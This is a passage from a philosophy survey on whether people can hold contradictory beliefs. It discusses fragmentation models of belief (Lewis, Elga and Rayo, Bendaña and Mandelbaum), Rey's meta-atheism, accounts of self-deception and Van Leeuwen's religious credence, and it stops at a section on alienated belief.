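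Gertler replies that in the first half of his sentence Nick expresses an occurrent judgement based on the evidence, and in the second he reports a standing belief that the evidence has not removed. She thinks people often talk this way in therapy. Someone may judge that a relative did her no wrong, recognise that she still believes he did, and try to bring the belief into line with her judgement. The remark about the rain, by contrast, sounds absurd because nothing suggests that the speaker's judgement and standing belief differ.

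Nick falls short of ideal rationality, because an ideally rational person's standing beliefs would adjust to her reasons immediately. But Gertler doubts that he is less rational than most people or to blame for the delay. Admitting that he has the superstitious belief may be a step towards losing it, and may deserve credit.

Schwitzgebel makes a related objection to Hunter, who holds that people can have "alienated" beliefs that they judge to be false. Schwitzgebel argues that nobody says they believe black people are less intelligent but repudiate the belief. He concedes that this may only reflect the conventions of speech, and that his own view also requires some unnatural ways of talking. Gertler's examples from therapy weaken the objection further, because sentences like this have an ordinary use in therapy.

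Gertler's reply explains how a standing belief can conflict with what someone judges at a particular moment, but not how someone can have two contradictory standing beliefs. If Nick has two such beliefs, he could also say "I believe that spilling salt brings bad luck, and I believe that it doesn't", meaning both halves as reports of beliefs he holds even when he is asleep. To explain this, Gertler has to rely on her claim that each set of conditions is enough for a standing belief.

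### Can the two profiles fit one person?

Schwitzgebel thinks it is generally impossible to fully believe a claim and its opposite. The dispositional profile for p includes judging that p when the question comes up and acting as though p were true. The profile for not-p includes judging and acting the other way, so anyone who matches one profile well must match the other badly. He mentions this argument only briefly, because it assumes his own account of belief and so risks begging the question.

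Gertler can reply that a sufficient condition need not be a whole profile. For tax purposes, one country may count a woman as resident because she has a permanent home there, and another because she spends most of the year there. She can be resident in both, although she doesn't live in either as fully as someone who never leaves it. Similarly, Nick might qualify as believing that salt is harmless because of what he remembers, and as believing that it brings bad luck because of how he acts, without matching either profile well.

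The reply is consistent, but it depends on the conditions being sufficient. They seem so in ordinary cases, where the rest of the profile is also present. Someone who recalls that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark will also look for the Danish parliament there and be surprised to read that it sits in Aarhus. We may agree that she believes it partly because we take these other dispositions for granted. Her case does not show that recall would still be enough if her other dispositions suggested that she did not believe it. Schwitzgebel denies that it would be, since he thinks a person who fully believes something must also "walk the walk". The action conditions are open to the same doubt, because people who throw salt over their shoulders to avoid bad luck will usually also say that spilling it is unlucky.

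Much of the disagreement about Nick is over which conditions are sufficient for belief. If the memory conditions and the action conditions are each sufficient, he believes both that salt is harmless and that it brings bad luck. If only the memory conditions are sufficient, he believes only that salt is harmless, and if only the action conditions are, he believes only that it brings bad luck. If neither set is sufficient when the other supports the opposite belief, he is in between.

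Schwitzgebel's second objection is that saying "Juliet believes both" invites confusion. A listener would have to ask in what respects Juliet acts like an egalitarian and in what respects she doesn't. Schwitzgebel doubts that adding "and so she believes both" to the answer would tell the listener anything more. He says he would understand the claim no better than a description of his computer as both reliable and unreliable.

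The objection is right that the new student needs to know which belief affects the grading, and that hearing Juliet has both doesn't settle this. But "both" can convey something that "in between" does not. Someone who has half forgotten a name is also in between on Schwitzgebel's view, and nobody would say that she believes it is one name and also believes it is another. Saying that Juliet has two beliefs suggests, perhaps falsely, that her dispositions fall into two organised groups, each of which works much as a belief does, combining with her desires and her other information.

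People sometimes say that part of Juliet believes one thing and part of her believes the opposite. Schwitzgebel asks how the parts would communicate, and how many of her other attitudes each part would have to duplicate. He allows that separate subsystems of a mind might contain contradictory representations, but if each representation played only part of a belief's role, he would again describe the person as in between believing and not believing.

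### Lewis's street and railway

Schwitzgebel also worries that someone with contradictory representations might tacitly believe everything, since anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone believes that a railway runs north-south and also believes that it doesn't. Her first belief implies that either the railway runs north-south or Princeton is in France. From this and her second belief, she can infer that Princeton is in France.

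In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis uses a mistake of his own to explain why this doesn't happen. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. East-west and north-south are 90 degrees apart, so even if the street and the railway each leaned 20 degrees towards the other, they would still be 50 degrees apart. The three beliefs therefore could not all be true.

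Lewis explained that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. One contained his belief about the street, another his belief about the railway, and both contained his belief that the street and railway were parallel. He was inclined to think that ordinary logic applies without restriction inside each fragment. In the street fragment, it would then follow that the railway runs within 40 degrees of east-west, and so does not run roughly north-south. In the railway fragment, it would similarly follow that the street does not run roughly east-west.

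| Claim | Street fragment | Railway fragment | True in at least one? | True in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The street runs roughly east-west | True | False | Yes | No |
| The railway runs roughly north-south | False | True | Yes | No |
| The two are roughly parallel | True | True | Yes | Yes |
| All three of these claims | False | False | No | No |

Lewis counted a claim as true according to his beliefs if it was true in at least one fragment. By this standard, he believed each of the three claims but not all three together. He also believed that the railway ran roughly north-south and, by implication, that it did not. But no fragment contained both of these beliefs, so he could not combine them to infer that Princeton is in France. An inference from a single premise is safe because it can't combine fragments, while an inference from several premises is safe only if they all come from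 the same fragment.

Lewis accepted that other standards are reasonable, including one on which a person believes a claim only if it is true in every fragment. By that standard, he believed that the street and the railway were parallel but had no belief about which way either ran. Suppose Juliet's mind is fragmented in the same way. If truth in one fragment is enough for belief, she believes both that the races are equal and that they are not. If truth in every fragment is required, she believes neither, which matches the two-valued version of Schwitzgebel's view, on which it is false that she believes either. Philosophers could therefore agree about the structure of her mind and still disagree about whether to say "both" or "neither".

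The example is also less like Juliet's case because Lewis had not noticed the conflict. When he put the three beliefs together, he immediately changed his mind and came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest. Nick, by contrast, has noticed his conflict and still throws the salt.

### Information for some purposes

Lewis's idea has since grown into a research programme. In *Seeing and believing* (2008), Andy Egan argued that people have several systems of beliefs rather than one, and that these guide different parts of their behaviour in different contexts. In *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), he recommends such models for cases where someone can use a piece of information for some purposes but not for others.

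Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans and can't remember. If what he could do depended only on whether he believes that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden, he would be able to answer both questions or neither.

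Elga and Rayo therefore use an "access table" to describe a person. It lists the information, true or false, that is available to her in each type of situation. A short table for Ben, the forgetful driver, might look like this.

| Situation | Information available to Ben |
|---|---|
| Someone asks him about the bridge | It is closed for a month |
| He sets off for work | It is open |
| He plans his errands | His way to work crosses the bridge |

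We can use each row, together with what Ben wants, to predict what he will do. In a more exact version, each row contains a set of credences instead of a list of claims. Elga and Rayo (2021) develop this into a decision theory in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, where a person's single state of mind consists of many credence functions, each tied to a type of choice.

This resembles Rowbottom's shifting view, but the table as a whole does not shift. Ben has all three rows while he is asleep, and Juliet would keep hers while she mowed the lawn. Schwitzgebel's complaint that shifting leaves a person's overall attitude undescribed therefore does not apply. But the table leaves open whether Ben believes that the bridge is closed. It replaces that question with a more detailed description, much as Schwitzgebel recommends, and Elga and Rayo count his early work among the views congenial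 to theirs. Someone can therefore accept fragmentation without saying that Juliet has both beliefs.

What counts as one situation also has to be clear. If every occasion had its own row, the table would list Ben's behaviour without explaining it, and if there were too few rows, it would leave out his lapses. Elga and Rayo look for a balance between covering as much behaviour as possible and describing it systematically. They don't claim that the rows correspond to parts of the mind, and two aliens with very different brains could have the same table.

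Elga and Rayo report Egan's suggestion that creatures like us may need fragmented minds. Our senses sometimes mislead us, but we immediately believe what we see. If each new belief spread at once through everything else we think, a single misperception could do a lot of damage.

### Fragments as stores in the mind

Bendaña and Mandelbaum make the bolder claim that fragments are real stores of information. They contrast this with the picture of belief as a single web, in which any change leads to adjustments everywhere else. On their theory, the mind removes contradictions within a fragment but need not remove those between fragments. It usually updates one fragment at a time and may keep copies of the same belief in several.

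Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that people open a new fragment when they enter a new environment. Suppose you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert. You store it with everything else you learned there, under a heading for the café, and you will recall it faster if something reminds you of the place. When you need information, your mind first searches the fragment that your surroundings have activated. If that fails, it tries a fragment with a relevant heading, then one that was active recently, and finally the largest one. They present these search rules as speculative.

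Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert as evidence that people store inconsistent beliefs. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and one group read in the next message that there had been none. Later, over 90 per cent of this group remembered the correction. But when asked about the fire itself, such as why it had been so intense, 90 per cent of those who had seen a correction still mentioned the paint or the gas. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original report and the correction, since they used both in their reasoning.

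This shows that people can keep using a claim after learning that it is false, but it is less clear that they still believe it. The participants had to explain a fire, and the correction had removed one explanation without providing another, so some may have given the only explanation they had. Bendaña and Mandelbaum assume that relying on a claim when reasoning about what really happened is enough for believing it, which Schwitzgebel would not accept.

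Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite a study in which people estimated quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later guessed again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess. They say this is because the two guesses drew on different fragments and so had different errors. But averaging would also help if both guesses came from the same information and each included some random error, so the study fits their theory but doesn't strongly support it.

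Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account of how fragments combine has trouble explaining the cases of Nick and Juliet. If two fragments with inconsistent contents become active together, they expect the fragments to merge and the mind to delete the weaker belief or move it elsewhere. This fits Lewis, who corrected his mistake as soon as he saw it, and Ben, who turns round at the closed bridge. But Nick can think "this is only a superstition" while he is throwing the salt, and Juliet can undervalue an essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. If both fragments are active in these cases, they should have merged.

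One reply comes from Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who hold that a mind may contain many copies of a belief. Nick might correct one copy in his own kitchen but still have another that becomes active in a restaurant. This explains why the superstition returns, but not why it survives the moment of conflict. They also mention evidence that fragments might switch on and off within a second, in which case Nick's two beliefs might never be active together. Rowbottom made a similar suggestion about fast shifts in confidence, and this one is just as hard to test. Another reply is that Juliet's beliefs may not directly contradict each other, since she could believe that the races are equal and that this student is not very bright. But then she would not believe a claim and its opposite, so her case would no longer illustrate the view.

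### What separates one fragment from another?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, doubts that fragments explain anything. He adapts Lewis's example to a man called Magellan, who sometimes gives directions as if two streets were parallel and sometimes as if they were at right angles. A fragmentationist says that different fragments are active on different occasions. But if calling a fragment active means only that the beliefs in it are guiding Magellan's behaviour, it doesn't explain why he acts on those beliefs on that occasion.

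The theory would be more informative if it specified when each fragment becomes active. Psychologists have already found that whether people retrieve a memory depends on how recently they last retrieved it, how often they have rehearsed it, and what cues are present. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". Norby thinks that once we have such findings, we no longer need to mention fragments. Fragments also don't match the divisions psychologists have found in memory. There is evidence that one system stores what people know about animals and another what they know about tools. But a picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses and not of facts about spiders, although both belong to the animal system. If her beliefs about octopuses conflicted with her beliefs about spiders, she could behave just like Magellan.

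A fragmentationist could make the weaker claim that anyone who believes something will act on it in at least some circumstances. Norby replies that this is true of other attitudes too. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know that the tooth isn't gold, but I go along with the description so that we can keep talking. In that conversation I act as though the tooth were gold, even though I don't believe it is.

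This matters for the contradictory belief view, because Juliet acts on each of her supposed beliefs only some of the time. A defender of the view has to explain why both count as beliefs when my attitude to the gold tooth does not. One difference is that I can drop the pretence whenever I like and would never bet on the tooth being gold, whereas Juliet's low expectations affect decisions she takes seriously, such as whom to hire. But this answer depends on how an attitude guides behaviour across many situations, and it doesn't use the idea of fragments.

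Bendaña and Mandelbaum's rules about headings and environments answer part of Norby's challenge, because they specify when a fragment becomes active without mentioning the behaviour it produces. Fragments then add something to the psychology of memory only if beliefs become available in groups, rather than each having its own set of cues. If recalling one thing learned in a place makes the other things learned there easier to recall, for example, the group itself helps to explain behaviour.

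A 2008 experiment by Almut Hupbach and colleagues gives some support to grouping. People memorised twenty everyday objects that the experimenters had placed in a blue basket, and later learned a second set laid out on a table. Some of them answered questions about the first session before learning the second set in the same room. When they later tried to list the first set, they wrongly included many objects from the second, but they did not make the opposite mistake. Others, who had no reminder and learned the second set in a different room, mixed up the sets much less. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the reminder reopened the first fragment and the new objects went into it. Memories of objects are very different from beliefs about race, but the result is more specific than the claim that people recall different things at different times.

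Others sympathetic to fragmentation also regard current models as incomplete. Egan's list of unsolved problems includes how to build fragmented models and how to judge whether fragmented beliefs are rational. Wolfgang Schwarz, writing in 2026 about people who fail to see what follows from what they know, finds such models promising but calls them "a crude simplification".

### Sommers on dissonant beliefs

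Fred Sommers suggested in "Dissonant Beliefs" (2009) that the two attitudes may be beliefs of different kinds. Philosophers usually treat belief as a relation between a person and a proposition, something that can be true or false. Sommers thought this describes only some beliefs, which he called *de dicto*. He considered beliefs *de mundo* more basic. In these, a person or an animal takes the world to be a certain way without considering any proposition. When a smoke alarm goes off, a dog can take its surroundings to be, in Sommers's phrase, "smoke-alarm-ish". Its owner can do the same, and may also form the *de dicto* belief that a smoke alarm is ringing.

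The two kinds can conflict. In one of Sommers's examples, a woman who doesn't believe in an afterlife still feels that her dead father is watching over her. She accepts the proposition that he is dead and gone, but she takes the world to be one that has him in it. Nick might likewise reject the proposition that spilling salt brings bad luck while taking the world to be one in which it does. On this account, neither of them accepts both a proposition and its negation. This makes it easier to see how someone can knowingly have both attitudes, which was difficult to explain with fragments.

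Schwitzgebel points out that Sommers doesn't say what such a person believes when nobody specifies the kind of belief. If the woman believes both that her father is gone and that he isn't, each in a different way, Sommers holds a version of the contradictory belief view. If there is no answer until someone specifies the kind of belief, his view is closer to Schwitzgebel's.

The division also seems too neat for some of the other cases. Juliet does more than accept a proposition about equality, since openly racist remarks shock her before she considers any argument. An atheist who prays under fire may, at that moment, be close to accepting the proposition that God exists. Ben could have two conflicting dispositions, neither of which involves a proposition. As he sets off for work, he might follow the car in front if it turned towards the new route, and drive straight on towards the closed bridge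 if it didn't. Schwitzgebel is willing to count Sommers's distinction as one way a person's dispositions can split, alongside self-deception and beliefs that vary with mood.

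## Belief read from behaviour, and the self-deceived avowal

On one view, a person believes what her actions and reactions reveal, and a conflicting avowal expresses something other than belief. Georges Rey defends a version of this view about religion and explains the avowal as self-deception. David Hunter also gives priority to behaviour, but his account allows for people who see themselves clearly.

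### Meta-atheism

Rey hypothesises that many Western adults who have learned some standard science and sincerely claim to believe in God are self-deceived, and at some level believe that God does not exist. He calls this view meta-atheism. He regularly teaches the standard arguments for the existence of God, and thought them so bad that he wondered how people as clever as Aquinas and Descartes could offer them, and then whether anyone really believed the conclusion.

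Rey doesn't say this is true of all such people, and he declines to speculate about anyone without that education. By "God" he means a supernatural being with a mind, who knows about human lives and cares about what is good. Someone who uses the word as a metaphor for love is making a different claim. Meta-atheism is a view about believers, not about God, so a theist could accept it. Rey is an atheist, but he hopes only to show that the hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously.

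He does not accuse believers of lying. An insincere person says something she would not avow if she were being truthful. Levy describes a likely example in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*. During the dispute over the size of the crowd at Donald Trump's first inauguration, Schaffner and Luks showed participants one photograph of that crowd and one of the crowd at Barack Obama's, and asked which showed more people. A substantial minority of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's crowd. Levy finds it very implausible that they saw more people there, and concludes that they were expressing support for Trump. A self-deceived person, by contrast, would avow the claim even in her private thoughts, but would not genuinely believe it.

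Rey draws this contrast between avowed and genuine attitudes from his 1988 paper on self-deception and akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement). He prefers to say that self-deceived people merely "think" or "avow" something, and that their genuine beliefs are the ones we would attribute to them on the objective evidence of their states and behaviour. Avowals and genuine beliefs can differ because people adjust what they say, and even what they consciously think, to suit an audience or a commitment. For example, parents exaggerate a child's talents even to themselves, and well-meaning communists disregarded Stalin's crimes. Rey suspects self-deception in such cases because these people are intelligent enough to draw the conclusion they resist.

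John Stuart Mill had noticed something similar in *On Liberty* (1859). Christians profess that the poor are blessed and that they should love their neighbours as themselves, but Mill thought that hardly one in a thousand judges their conduct by these teachings rather than by the customs of their country, class or denomination. Without calling them insincere, he said that they hold the teachings as "dead beliefs" and act on them only as far as people usually do. Rey takes this to be substantially his own view, but Mill's claim is weaker in one respect, because someone can lack a "living" belief in a doctrine without believing that the doctrine is false.

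### The argument

Rey's case has four main steps:

1. The reasons for thinking that God does not exist are obvious.
2. The people in question can follow these reasons, since they reason in the same way about other subjects.
3. When the subject is religion, their thought and conduct are peculiar in specific ways.
4. The best explanation is that they are self-deceived, and at some level believe that God does not exist.

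For the first premise, Rey relies on the principle that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, at least after someone has looked. A parent who has searched under the bed and checked the locks does not stay agnostic about the bogeyman. Similarly, we would expect a perfectly good and all-powerful creator to have made a moral world and to answer more prayers. Religious experiences don't provide the missing evidence, because nobody could tell from a feeling of God's presence that the being was eternal or had created the universe. Rey thinks anyone with an average high-school education can appreciate all this. He calls the idea that such questions require a philosophical theory the "philosophy fallacy".

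Berčić (2005), in *Rey's Meta-Atheism*, argues that atheists who discuss philosophy commit no fallacy, because they are answering theists' arguments. He accepts the principle about absence of evidence but says it depends on context and needs qualification. Everyone agrees that a bogeyman under the bed would be visible, whereas theists and atheists disagree about what traces God would leave. If settling that disagreement takes philosophical argument, the reasons for atheism are less obvious than Rey supposes.

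People can also have good reason to distrust what seems obvious. Levy gives the example of the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another to show there is no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. When Marilyn vos Savant wrote that switching raises the chance of winning to 2/3, more than 10,000 people, some with PhDs in mathematics, sent her derisive letters. She was right, and they would have done better to defer to her. A churchgoer who trusts theologians may likewise assume they have answers to Rey's objections. Even if she is wrong to trust them, she need not be deceiving herself.

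Believers may not have drawn the conclusion, even if the reasons are obvious and they can follow them. Rey admits that most people have not thought much about the arguments. They may be disposed to reject God's existence if they considered the question impartially, but a disposition to believe something is not yet a belief. Rey therefore needs the peculiarities to show that these people already disbelieve.

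### The peculiarities

Rey gives eleven reasons for his view. The first is that the case for atheism is obvious. The second is that people defend God's existence with arguments they would reject on any other subject. For example, some argue that because every event has a cause, one thing must have caused them all, which doesn't follow. Rey says most defenders see the mistake as soon as someone points it out, but then try to repair the argument. Their attempts at repair would be suspicious if their belief depended on the argument, but it may not, just as a mathematician who finds a gap in a proof often goes on believing the theorem.

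Believers also tolerate stories that would otherwise horrify them. Rey tells his students that a local judge released a murderer whom he loved, then went home and shot his own son to atone for the crime. Those who don't notice the parallel with the crucifixion look appalled. Rey also had a Catholic friend who, as a child, ate ashes with her breakfast to imitate a saint. Her devout mother told her never to do anything so foolish again. But a believer may think that God has authority that no judge has, and the mother could admire the saint without wanting a child to copy her. Levy (2024) adds that when a belief seems bizarre to us, we can't reliably infer that someone acquired it irrationally.

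Rey finds it odd that believers rely on ancient texts but show little interest in which translation or gospel is authentic, even though a mistake could matter a great deal. Deference may explain this too, since few people who accept what a physics textbook says have checked it against the experiments.

Religious believers also resist questions of detail. Jurors in the O. J. Simpson murder trial wanted to know about DNA and how he had reached the airport in time, and physicists study the first three minutes of the universe. But when Rey asks how God's saying "Let there be light" produced light, people tell him not to take it literally, call it a mystery, or giggle. Levy suggests instead that people often learn from others that something is true without learning much more about it. Even people who have studied some evolution in college tend to reason in ways that conflict with it, because it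 is hard to understand, yet they still believe in it. Similarly, someone who has no idea how God made light may still believe that he did.

Rey compares asking for details about the creation to asking what Hamlet had for breakfast, which suggests that believers treat religious claims as fiction. But the question about Hamlet has no answer because Shakespeare did not write one, whereas a believer can hold that the question about the creation has an answer that only God knows.

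Religious stories also seem to work as symbols. Rey asks whether one afternoon on a cross could really balance the crimes of Hitler and Stalin. The question matters less if the crucifixion is a symbol, since a symbol need not be as large as what it stands for. A Christian could reply that the value of the sacrifice depends on who suffered, not on how much.

Rey also thinks believers look at the world selectively. They see God in mountains and the sea, but not in Alzheimer's disease or the vast regions of space where nothing could live. They seldom ask why most of humanity, for most of history, had never heard of their God. This may be ordinary confirmation bias, since people also tend to notice what supports their view when they genuinely believe it.

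Many believers respond to such problems by appealing to mystery. Rey objects that the police would not arrest someone because it was a mystery how he could have committed the murder. He suspects that people are so sure God's ways are unknowable because they unconsciously realise there is nothing to know. But anyone who believed in an infinite mind would expect to understand very little of it.

Others appeal to faith, though nobody claims to know by faith that the number of stars is even. Rey compares religious faith to the loyalty of a father who trusts his son's honesty despite what the police say, and thinks such loyalty makes self-deception more likely. The loyalty could also be a way of coping with doubt about something a person genuinely believes, and the father may really think his son is honest.

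### Grief and prayer

The last peculiarity Rey describes is that believers' reactions and behaviour conflict with the beliefs they profess. He imagines a loving couple who are both seriously ill. In one version, the wife leaves for a luxurious convalescent hospital, and her husband will join her in two years. In the other, she is about to die, and doctors have told him that he will die in two years. If he believes in heaven, he should be at least as glad in the second case, since they will have eternal bliss together. But Rey bets that he would grieve like anyone else.

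Another difference between the cases is that the husband can telephone the hospital. A belief in heaven is also compatible with doubt. If the mourner is 75 per cent confident that they will meet again, he still sees a one in four chance that he has lost her for ever. His grief suggests that he is not certain of heaven, but it doesn't show that he believes there is none.

Rey also asks why people who pray for the sick don't want scientists to test whether prayer works, as they would if someone told them that soya beans prevent cancer. He says he would stand corrected if anyone had seriously studied the matter. Herbert Benson and colleagues had published a trial of prayer for 1,802 heart-bypass patients in 2006. Rey would probably reply that most believers find such trials silly. He also points out that nobody expects prayer to turn a wooden leg into a real one. This is better evidence for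 his view, because it suggests people know where prayer would visibly fail. But they may believe instead that God rarely performs such miracles.

Together, the peculiarities are good evidence that many religious attitudes differ from ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that there is beer in the fridge. They are much weaker evidence that believers have a hidden belief that God does not exist, because doubt, deference and a vague understanding of the doctrine would produce many of the same reactions.

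### Knowing better

Rey cares about the psychological structure, not about whether anyone calls the avowal a belief. He allows that a self-deceived churchgoer may also believe in God at some further level. Gertler could accept both points, and the churchgoer would then have two inconsistent beliefs, as Nick may have about spilled salt.

Rey's account remains distinctive in claiming that one of the two attitudes is better informed and that a motive keeps the other in place. On his account, the churchgoer knows better, but loyalty to her family, a public commitment or the consoling stories of her childhood keep her from admitting it. Gertler's account of Nick requires no such motive. Rey applies the same standard to himself. He says that he might be devout in some recess of his mind, which could explain why he worships Bach, but that at some level he would still know better.

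Rey does not always side with behaviour. Chris Bernard pointed out to him that many people who should know better knock on wood after boasting. Rey calls such attitudes "ossified beliefs", thin, isolated beliefs that survive rational reflection. Nick's superstition seems to be one. He disavows it, and his disavowal is better informed than the superstition, although his behaviour fits the superstition. Rey thinks that such an attitude becomes self-deceptive only when the person endorses it as more than superstition.

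### What self-deception might be

The word "self-deception" suggests that people do to themselves what a liar does to someone else. A liar believes one thing and gets another person to believe the opposite. Someone who did this to herself would have to believe both and hide her intention from herself. Porcher (2012), in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, reviews how philosophers have dealt with this problem. David Pears divided the mind into parts that act like separate rational agents, and Donald Davidson divided it into compartments that work independently.

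Alfred Mele avoids the problem by giving up the comparison with lying. He holds that a person is self-deceived in coming to believe something if

- the belief is false,
- she treats the relevant evidence in a way that her motives bias,
- this biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way, and
- the evidence she has supports the opposite more strongly.

A parent who wants his son to be innocent might look hard for evidence of his son's innocence and pay little attention to the rest. He would end up with one false belief, and he need not have believed the truth first. If a churchgoer deceived herself in this way, she would genuinely believe in God, contrary to Rey. This kind of self-deception also requires the belief to be false, so nobody could show that she was self-deceived in this way without showing that God does not exist, a question Rey's thesis leaves open.

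Amélie Rorty's example of Dr Androvna is harder for Mele to handle. Androvna is a cancer specialist who ignores and misdescribes her own symptoms, which any medical student would recognise as those of advanced cancer. She deflects her friends' questions, but she is drawing up a detailed will and writing affectionate letters that hint at farewell, though she seldom wrote letters before. Suppose she sincerely says she is well. The table shows what different accounts imply about her.

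| Account | What Androvna believes | What her avowal expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Divided mind (Pears, Davidson) | That she is well and that she is ill, in separate parts of her mind | One of her two beliefs |
| Motivated bias (Mele) | That she is well, but that there is a significant chance she is ill | A false belief |
| Avowal without belief (Robert Audi) | Unconsciously, that she is ill | A disposition to affirm that she is well |
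| Thinking without believing (Kent Bach) | That she is ill | A thought that keeps what she believes out of her mind |
| Indeterminacy (Eric Funkhouser) | If she is deeply conflicted, there may be no fact about which she believes | An attitude that may be neither clearly belief nor clearly something else |

Mele's answer explains why Androvna made a will, since people often prepare for things they think unlikely. Paul Noordhof doubts that she could go on believing she was well while also believing there was a significant chance that she was not. Porcher adds that a desire to be well cannot by itself explain why she avoids the evidence. He gives the example of wanting a journal to accept his paper. He would have no motive to avoid signs of rejection unless he represented rejection in some way as at least possible. This representation need not be a belief, and Mele mentions suspicion as another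 possibility. Porcher objects that Mele would then need to explain what a suspicion is and how it could override a belief.

Rey's view is closest to those of Audi and Bach, who hold that a self-deceived person has a true belief that her avowal conceals. Bach describes self-deception as repeated avoidance of a truth that is "dangerously close at hand". This fits Androvna, who changes the subject when friends ask about her health. It would also fit a churchgoer who became uneasy and changed the subject when asked how God made light, but it would fit less clearly if she giggled because she found the question odd.

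Funkhouser argued in 2005 that this kind of avoidance shows that the self-deceived know or believe the truth. By 2009 he thought some cases were too conflicted for there to be a fact about what the person believed. Porcher likewise concludes that it is inaccurate to ascribe either belief to the self-deceived. On these later views, self-deception would be a cause of in-between belief and would not show that the avowal was false.

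### When belief is costly

Many religious people fast or give away money for their religion, and some die for it. These sacrifices are hard to explain if they think the religion is false. If grief at a funeral is evidence that a mourner doesn't believe in heaven, these sacrifices should be evidence that the people who make them believe in God. Levy's *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* surveys evidence that religious and supernatural beliefs often guide behaviour well beyond religious settings.

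Rey accepts that people may even die for claims they don't actually believe. Loyalty to a group could explain this, since soldiers die for causes they privately doubt. But if a churchgoer's sacrifices can have a source other than belief, so can her grief. Rey needs a reason to treat her grief as revealing what she believes and her sacrifices as loyalty. He could say that grief is less likely to be a performance because people don't plan it, as they do their sacrifices. But this wouldn't explain why some people spontaneously feel terror of hell or lasting guilt over a secret sin.

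Failing to act can also be strong evidence of what people believe. Polls suggested that many millions of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory that senior Democrats were abusing children at a named pizzeria in Washington, but hardly any acted on it. Levy argues that if so many people had truly believed this, some would have organised a rescue, since several hundred thousand would have lived within easy driving distance. He thinks many were insincere or mistaken about their own beliefs. The inaction matters here because anyone who believed the story would have known what to do, where to go and why it was urgent, whereas religious doctrines seldom require such specific action.

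### Religious credence

In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, Van Leeuwen (2014) explains much of Rey's evidence without assuming hidden disbelief. He thinks "belief" covers at least two different attitudes, just as "jade" covers two minerals.

Factual beliefs guide behaviour in every setting where they are relevant. In a 1996 experiment by Golomb and Kuersten, adults pretended to have a picnic with children, using modelling dough as a biscuit. When an adult took a real bite of the dough, the children were surprised, which shows that they still knew it was dough while they played. Factual beliefs also fill in the background when people imagine things. Someone who imagines Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat will probably imagine it sinking, because she believes that it is marble and that marble sinks. Contrary evidence tends to destroy a factual belief whether the person likes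 it or not.

Van Leeuwen calls the other attitude religious credence, which is unrelated to credence in Rowbottom's sense of a degree of confidence. It is tied to a sense of how one ought to live, people elaborate on it freely, and it depends more on the authority of special figures than on evidence. He cites research by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris on the Vezo of Madagascar, who believe in the power of their ancestors when thinking about tombs, dreams or illnesses, but in other contexts think of death as total annihilation. Romy Sauvayre studied people who had left cults. In 71 per cent of cases, the final stage of doubt began with a conflict of values, such as discovering that the guru had behaved immorally. Pascal Boyer reports that religious specialists among the Kwaio improvise new details about their ancestors, whereas people don't improvise details about ordinary matters such as what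 is in a cupboard.

Boyer's example is compatible with Rey's claim that believers resist detail, because Rey means details that would link a story to evidence, such as signs of God's activity in the fossil record. People can invent new stories about their ancestors while finding it absurd to test them.

In his 2023 book *Religion as Make-Believe*, Van Leeuwen suggests that religious credences help to maintain group identities. A doctrine that everyone had to accept on the evidence would not distinguish members from outsiders. Berčić had also urged anyone studying religion to consider its links with emotion and identity. On Van Leeuwen's account, a churchgoer who professes a doctrine need not be deceiving herself, any more than the children at the picnic were. Rey would be right about her only if she also factually believed that there was no God.

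In his review of Van Leeuwen's *Religion as Make-Believe*, Schwitzgebel accepts that some people have religious credences. Someone at a Passover meal might affirm that God spared the firstborn sons of Israel and readily agree the next day that it never happened. But some young-Earth creationists reject mainstream science because it conflicts with their religious doctrines, which suggests that they factually believe those doctrines. Van Leeuwen acknowledges such people but gives no systematic evidence of how common they are.

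Schwitzgebel also asks why people feel pressure to reconcile their religion with the facts. People can comfortably believe that the Earth is billions of years old while imagining that it is young. But most people who say they believe in a recent creation will probably insist that the scientists are wrong, and those who accept the science will probably treat the story as a myth. We would expect this if accepting the creation story and accepting the science involved the same attitude. Schwitzgebel presents this pattern as a testable conjecture.

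Weak belief could also explain why words and behaviour disagree. One member of an American evangelical movement said that a shock from a coffeemaker was a demonic attack, but also repaired the machine. Van Leeuwen takes behaviour like this as a sign of religious credence. Schwitzgebel replies that someone who was 75 per cent confident that a demon was responsible would still have good reason to fix the wiring.

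Levy makes a broader objection in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*. He argues that in many cases, though far from all, people fail to act on a religious belief because of its content, not because they have a special attitude towards it. He says he finds it hard to know exactly how to act on his own belief that all people are equal. This difficulty might excuse some of Juliet's behaviour, but she surely knows that believing in equality means marking essays by the same standard.

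Schwitzgebel thinks most of the attitudes people care about fall somewhere between factual belief and religious credence. One of his examples is the view that all races are intellectually equal. People who hold it may ignore some contrary evidence, half-choose to be convinced, and use the idea in some settings more than others.

### Alienated belief

Self-deception does not explain the case where Juliet is fully aware of her bias and wants to change. If her behaviour shows that she believes the races are unequal, she may know that she believes it.

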